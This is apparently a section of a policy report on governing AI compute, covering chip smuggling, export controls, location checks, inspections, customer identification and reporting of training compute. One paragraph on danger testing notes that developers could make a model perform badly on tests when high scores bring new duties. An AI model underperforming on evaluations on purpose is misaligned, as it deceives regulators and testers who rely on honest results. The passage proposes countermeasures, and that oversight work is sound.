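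Investigators have evidence about smuggling that the public can't see. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments.

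Nvidia has changed its public position that there was no evidence of diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Congress is also trying to find out how much the government knew. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia.

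Even if prosecutors released every case file, the files wouldn't provide a national total, because the number of undetected cases would still be a guess. The results of end-use checks could help if BIS chose buyers at random, but it has so few officers in Asia that it has good reason to visit the most suspicious buyers instead.

The Chinese government probably knows more about the chips in China than any other government does. It decides which H200s may enter, and a Chinese official has publicly given a figure for the country's total computing capacity. Owners of smuggled chips also have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington.

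### Which questions officials could answer today

These judgements assume that officials use the records they already have, without demanding new ones from companies.

| Question | Could officials answer it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many licensed H200s reached China? | Yes, in Washington | Kessler's statement to Congress; test results for each shipment |
| How many H200s went to American customers? | Yes, up to the latest application | Exporters must state the number |
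| Which models exceed the EU threshold? | Mostly, in Brussels | Developers must notify the Commission, but many older models have until August 2027 to comply |
| Which models exceed the state thresholds? | Partly | The Commission can request exact figures; the states apparently can't rely on a reporting duty |
| Who owns and uses the world's AI chips? | No | No current law discussed here requires a full count |
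| How much compute abroad do Chinese companies rent? | Not yet | The first licence applications under the November rule are due by February |
| How many chips were smuggled into China? | Only in part | Investigators have case files, but no record of undetected cases |
| How many AI chips does Huawei make? | Probably only in Beijing | The American forecast for 2025 was far below current outside estimates |
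| Have export controls slowed Chinese AI? | No | Secret assessments exist, but nobody can observe China without the controls |
| Do thresholds catch the riskiest models? | No | Nobody has tested a random sample from both sides of a threshold |

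## Which new data would answer which question?

Company records already contain most of the numbers that public data lacks, but governments would have to collect new data to learn how many exported chips have gone missing and how dangerous the models below the legal thresholds are.

Eight proposals would each fill part of the gap. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Proposal | What it records | Who would hold it | Extra cost | Status in early December 2026 |
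|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published training compute | Operations used for each model | Developers, then everyone | Very low | The EU can request it but needn't publish it; US states don't ask for it |
| Periodic chip reports | Chips by model, country, owner and user | A government department or statistical agency | Low | No general duty; a 2024 US proposal never became final |
| Registry of chip sales | Serial number, buyer and each resale | Chipmakers or the Commerce Department | Medium | No general duty |
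| Location checks | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | Chipmakers, cloud companies or the Commerce Department | Medium | The Chip Security Act is before Congress |
| Customer identification | Who rents chips, who owns the renter and how many chips they use | Cloud companies | Medium | Part of some export rules; no general US duty |
| Separate customs codes | Number and value of AI chips and servers crossing a border | Customs agencies | Low | Countries can add their own codes; a shared code needs international agreement |
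| Data-centre surveys | Chips, power and idle time at each site | A statistical or energy agency | Medium | The EU collects power figures but not chip counts |
| Linked model dataset | Compute, danger tests and incidents for each model | A regulator or safety institute | High | Nobody has a duty to build it |

### Training compute

Developers that sell large models in the EU already have to work out their training compute, so publishing it would take almost no extra effort. Publishing a range such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to show which thresholds a model exceeds. But to compare the efficiency of Chinese and American developers, researchers would need the total to within about 30%, split into pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

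Developers can reasonably object that an exact figure helps their rivals, who could use it to estimate what a model cost and how efficient its developer's methods are. Developers could instead publish a range, which reveals much less, and then the exact figure a year later, when it would be less useful to rivals but still useful to researchers.

Checking that the figures are true is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud bills could provide a partial check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies' ordinary records are probably enough to recognise large-scale training and calculate how much compute it used, without access to the customer's code or data.

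Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its cloud provider billed it for 60 million H100-hours. At peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the report implies a utilisation of 37%, which is normal. If the bill was for 200 million hours, the implied utilisation is 11%, and an auditor should ask what the other hours were for. The developer might have spent them on experiments, which the EU doesn't count, so low utilisation is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the report is false.

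This check requires an outside supplier, but Google trains its models on its own chips. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same duties to apply to the part of a company that supplies compute to its own AI lab.

Chips could also count their own operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but they exist for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance* considers them the weakest option against a developer that wants to cheat. It cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Regulators will probably have to rely on paperwork until the early 2030s.

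### Chip holdings and data centres

Seven American companies own roughly 78% of the world's AI compute. If each reported the chips it had running on a fixed date, by model, country and user, those reports would replace most of the guesswork about ownership. The companies should probably report twice a year, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

Both the owners and the users of chips should report them. For example, SpaceX and Anthropic would each list the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. If the two numbers differ, one of the companies has made a mistake or is hiding something. Recording the owner and the user separately also keeps analysts from counting the same chips twice.

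Companies would object that a list of sites and chip counts could help spies, saboteurs and competitors. The agency could publish only national totals, but if only two companies have AI chips in a country, each can subtract its own chips from the total to get the other's. Statistical agencies usually withhold such totals or merge them into a figure for a larger region. The American total would be safe to publish, but many small countries, where current estimates are worst, would be counted only in regional totals.

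Vetted researchers could still work with the full records. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers use confidential business data in secure facilities and checks their results before release. The same arrangement would let outsiders test the official totals without making the data centres' locations public.

Companies also have a reason to hide chips if the agency that collects the numbers can punish them for what they report. Chinese supercomputer owners stopped submitting to the Top500 after the United States imposed sanctions following earlier announcements. A statistical agency barred from passing individual answers to investigators would probably get more honest reports, but export-control officials couldn't use those reports to catch violators.

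A survey of data centres would cover the smaller owners. The agency could ask every large site and a random sample of the rest about their chips, their power and how much of the time the chips are busy. The results would show the delay before new chips start running. Depending on that delay alone, 12 or 16 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

Data-centre operators often can't answer such questions because many of them rent space to companies that bring their own servers, so the survey would have to reach those tenants too. Power figures are a poor substitute because monitoring could mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, no published study measures how often this would happen.

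### Sales and customs records

The simplest registry would be a quarterly table of chips shipped, by model and country, which would replace estimates based on prices. Chipmakers could accept it fairly easily because it would not name buyers, though they might still want publication delayed by one or two quarters to protect their pricing.

A full registry would record each chip's serial number, first buyer and later sales. Nvidia has reportedly started to collect similar information for its own use. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies, must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs. Nvidia hasn't published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia, which decides who gets its scarce chips, may know more about their users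 than any government does.

A registry alone can't show how many chips are smuggled, because smugglers won't register their sales. But it would list the last buyer who reported honestly, which would give investigators a place to start. It would also give inspectors a complete list from which to choose chips to check.

Some companies may also fear what a government could later do with a registry. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes one proposal to combine chip registries with limits on operations as part of a "Global Compute Pause Button". A law could restrict use of the records to statistics and export enforcement, but a later legislature could lift the restriction.

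Separate customs codes for advanced computing chips and servers would make trade data more useful and require little extra work. Exporters already have to determine whether a chip or server falls under the export-control categories for advanced computing, and customs agencies could use the same definition. The declaration should include the number of chips in each server, because that number can't be calculated from the shipment's value when prices are unknown.

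With such a code, China's records would show whether the $3.2 billion gap in its server trade with Malaysia involved AI servers or ordinary ones. Smugglers could still misdeclare AI servers on export, but the Chinese importer's declaration might then contradict theirs. The US or Taiwan could add a national code fairly quickly, but an international code would take years because the World Customs Organization revises its list only about every five years.

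### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make exporters equip advanced chips sold abroad with some way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the committee vote as 42 to 0.

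The bill will probably become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The final text was not yet public on December 4.

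The data the Chip Security Act would produce depends on which method the Commerce Department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip. Company statements add little, since a smuggler would sign a false one. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the March version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The requirement covers chips that companies export or transfer, so it would probably not apply to many chips already abroad.

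A trusted server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply, because nothing travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away. A round trip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, or another machine nearby could answer instead.

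Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but it may not be enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore, because parts of the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore. Location checks would therefore be more useful for detecting smuggling than for estimating each country's share of compute.

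The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not said in writing that it could meet them, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America reports.

Nvidia itself has since weakened the industry's objection. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies of this kind outside the United States must run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software combines signal delays with automatic reports from the servers and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even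 if all these chips were Blackwells, they would make up less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

Privacy is a reasonable concern, particularly for foreign owners. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says signal-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a bare signal, which reveals little beyond a distance. Automatic reports from a server could reveal much more, such as how busy it is, so the rules should limit what the software may send.

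If a chip doesn't respond, it could be in China, it could be broken, or its owner could have disconnected it from the internet for security. Someone still has to check in person to find out which.

### An example of random inspection

Suppose officials have a list of 50,000 AI servers that companies exported to Southeast Asia. They choose 400 at random, visit each one's registered address and can't find 12 of them. The loss rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%. For the whole list, that means about 1,500 missing servers, and probably between 800 and 2,600.

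Scandals can't show what share of servers is missing, because nobody knows how many missing servers go undiscovered. Random inspections also become predictably more precise as the sample grows. If 48 of 1,600 inspected servers were missing, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would narrow to about 2.2% to 4%.

The 12 servers might not be in China. An owner might have moved some to another site without updating the records, sent some for repair, or sold some to a buyer in India. Thieves could have taken others. Suppose investigators trace five to China and four to harmless places but never find the other three. Then between five and eight of the 400 servers went to China, or 1.25% to 2%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be from 0.4% to 3.9%.

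Refusals can matter even more than sampling error. If the owners of another 20 servers don't let the inspectors in, the loss rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all 20 are present, to 8%, if all are missing. The US could reduce refusals by making consent to inspections a condition of export licences, which the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It would also need the host governments to cooperate.

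The inspectors have to come with little warning. The March version of the bill mentions "periodic on-site audits or inventories" but doesn't require them to be random. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, points out that owners who know the date can prepare. They could, for example, borrow servers for the day or put the right labels on empty cases. Inspectors should therefore switch the servers on and read the serial numbers from the chips.

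To save travel, inspectors might visit 40 sites and check 10 servers at each. But smuggling tends to be concentrated, as the Megaspeed case suggests, so all 12 missing servers could come from two of the 40 sites. The 95% interval for the share of sites with missing servers would then run from 0.6% to 17%. Checking a few servers at each of many sites is much more informative than checking the same total number at a few sites.

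At an assumed $10,000 per visit, 400 inspections would cost $4 million, slightly more than the price of one rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Staffing is a tighter limit than money. The US had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, so 400 visits a year would come to about 67 each, on top of their other work.

Tips are still a better way to catch individual smugglers, because they lead directly to suspicious buyers. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to encourage tips through a whistleblower incentive programme, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). But the number of tips depends on the reward and press coverage as well as the amount of smuggling, so tips could double after the programme began without any increase in smuggling.

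Inspectors could also find every server in place and learn nothing about who is renting them.

### Customer identification

Cloud companies can count the chips that Chinese developers rent only if they know who owns each large customer. Heim and colleagues compare this with the identity checks that banks and airlines already have to run on their customers. The revoked 2023 executive order would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to also cover domestic customers who use compute on the scale of frontier developers.

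Export controls have restored some of this duty. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of H200s to check their own customers, so that banned users can't reach the chips remotely. Under the November rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. Once a supplier has done that, reporting how many chips those customers rent would take little extra work. The Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so researchers can still ask for such a report.

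The privacy objection is serious for ordinary cloud customers but fairly weak for the largest ones. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours and would cost roughly $9 million to $32 million at the rental prices mentioned earlier. A duty that started at a tenth of that much compute would apply only to customers who spend around a million dollars or more. The provider would need their names, owners and chip-hours, but not their code or data.

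The limit in the November rule, about 760 H100s, is high by comparison. In a year, that many chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough to reach the EU threshold.

Customers can also divide their work among several providers, none of which sees the total. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold. This works only for chip-hours rented from a single provider. To add up rentals across providers, an agency would need reports from all of them, with reporting required well below the legal limit. A shell company with a hidden Chinese owner could still avoid being counted, so the official total would be a minimum.

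Ordinary bills are enough to count rented chips, but providers could also classify what their customers are doing. Researchers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power and network traffic. If only 1% of jobs are AI training, though, and the classifier mislabels 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, about 16% of the jobs it flags are AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance* also notes that nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who disguise their work.

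If only the US imposes these duties, customers may move to providers elsewhere, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. In the meantime, US export rules provide some leverage because most foreign providers want Nvidia's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened consequences, including new licence requirements, for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule.

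### Linking compute, danger tests and incidents

A dataset that links models' training compute to danger tests and incidents needs one row per model version, with its approximate number of users. Each version also needs a common identifier, which incident reports would have to include, because developers often update a model without changing its name.

The parts of this dataset have different legal owners. The European Commission can obtain training compute figures and California receives incident reports, but neither has danger test results for a random sample of smaller models. Because many of these records are confidential, a legislature might have to authorise agencies to share them.

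Publishing the complete dataset would be a mistake, because a table of small, downloadable models ranked by how much they help with biological weapons would help people who want to build such weapons. Regulators could publish the two error rates and let vetted researchers check the individual results. If a high score brings new duties, developers have a reason to make a model perform badly on the tests, so the testers should run the tests themselves and keep some of the questions secret.

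The testing is expensive and its quality is uncertain, so it makes sense to start small. Sastry and colleagues suggest small pilots before governments adopt such measures widely, as do Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A pilot might test 50 randomly chosen models below a threshold. If none were dangerous, the share of dangerous models below the threshold would probably be under about 6%. In a population of 400, that could still mean 24 dangerous models, but it would be far better than no estimate. If several were dangerous, regulators would quickly learn that the threshold misses too many dangerous models.

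Small pilots would also help with the other proposals. One developer and one cloud company could try to reconcile their figures for a single training run, with an auditor who reports only whether the figures agree. Pilots like this would show how often honest records disagree, before anyone treats a disagreement as evidence of cheating.

### What to collect first

No proposal answers every question. In the matrix, "largely" means honest and complete data would settle most of the question, and "partly" means such data would narrow the estimates. The row for location checks includes random inspections.

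| Data | Owners and users | Country shares | Smuggling | Rental abroad | Effect of controls | Models over thresholds | Riskiest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | – | – | – | – | Partly | Largely | Partly |
| Chip reports | Largely | Largely | – | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Sales registry | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – | – |
| Location checks | – | Partly | Largely | – | Partly | – | – |
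| Customer identification | Partly | Partly | – | Largely | Partly | Partly | – |
| Customs codes | – | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Data-centre surveys | Partly | Largely | – | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Linked model dataset | – | – | – | – | – | Partly | Largely |

None of the new data in the table would largely answer the question about the effect of export controls, because no record can show how China's AI industry would have developed without them.

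A new number is most valuable when a plausible answer would change what a government does. On that basis, a reasonable order would be:

1. **Chips rented to Chinese-owned customers.** The controls on rental are new, and Congress is considering stricter ones. Losing rented compute could cost Chinese developers a tenth of their supply or more than a third. Many suppliers already have to investigate their customers' owners, so the count would be cheap.
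2. **Random inspections, with a sales list to draw them from.** A loss rate of 0.5% would suggest that the new licence requirements for Southeast Asia burden many honest buyers for little benefit. A rate of 10% would justify much stricter checks. The Commerce Department will probably have to choose its methods within a year or so.
3. **A pilot of the linked model dataset.** It would take longer than the others, but it could overturn a policy instead of adjusting it. If most dangerous models are below the thresholds, the EU and three American states are relying on the wrong filter.
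4. **Training compute, published in ranges.** This would rarely change a decision by itself, but it costs almost nothing and the linked dataset depends on it. California could add one line to the reports that developers already publish.
5. **Quarterly shipments and customs codes.** These would improve nearly every estimate of national shares and help reveal suspicious trade routes.
6. **Full chip reports and data-centre surveys.** They would answer the most questions about ownership and location, but few current rules depend on the answers. No law would change if Google DeepMind turned out to have more compute than OpenAI.

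A government that wanted an international limit on AI development, such as the halt Barnett and Scher favour, would move the last item to the top of the list. Countries couldn't verify a limit on chips without first agreeing on how many each has.
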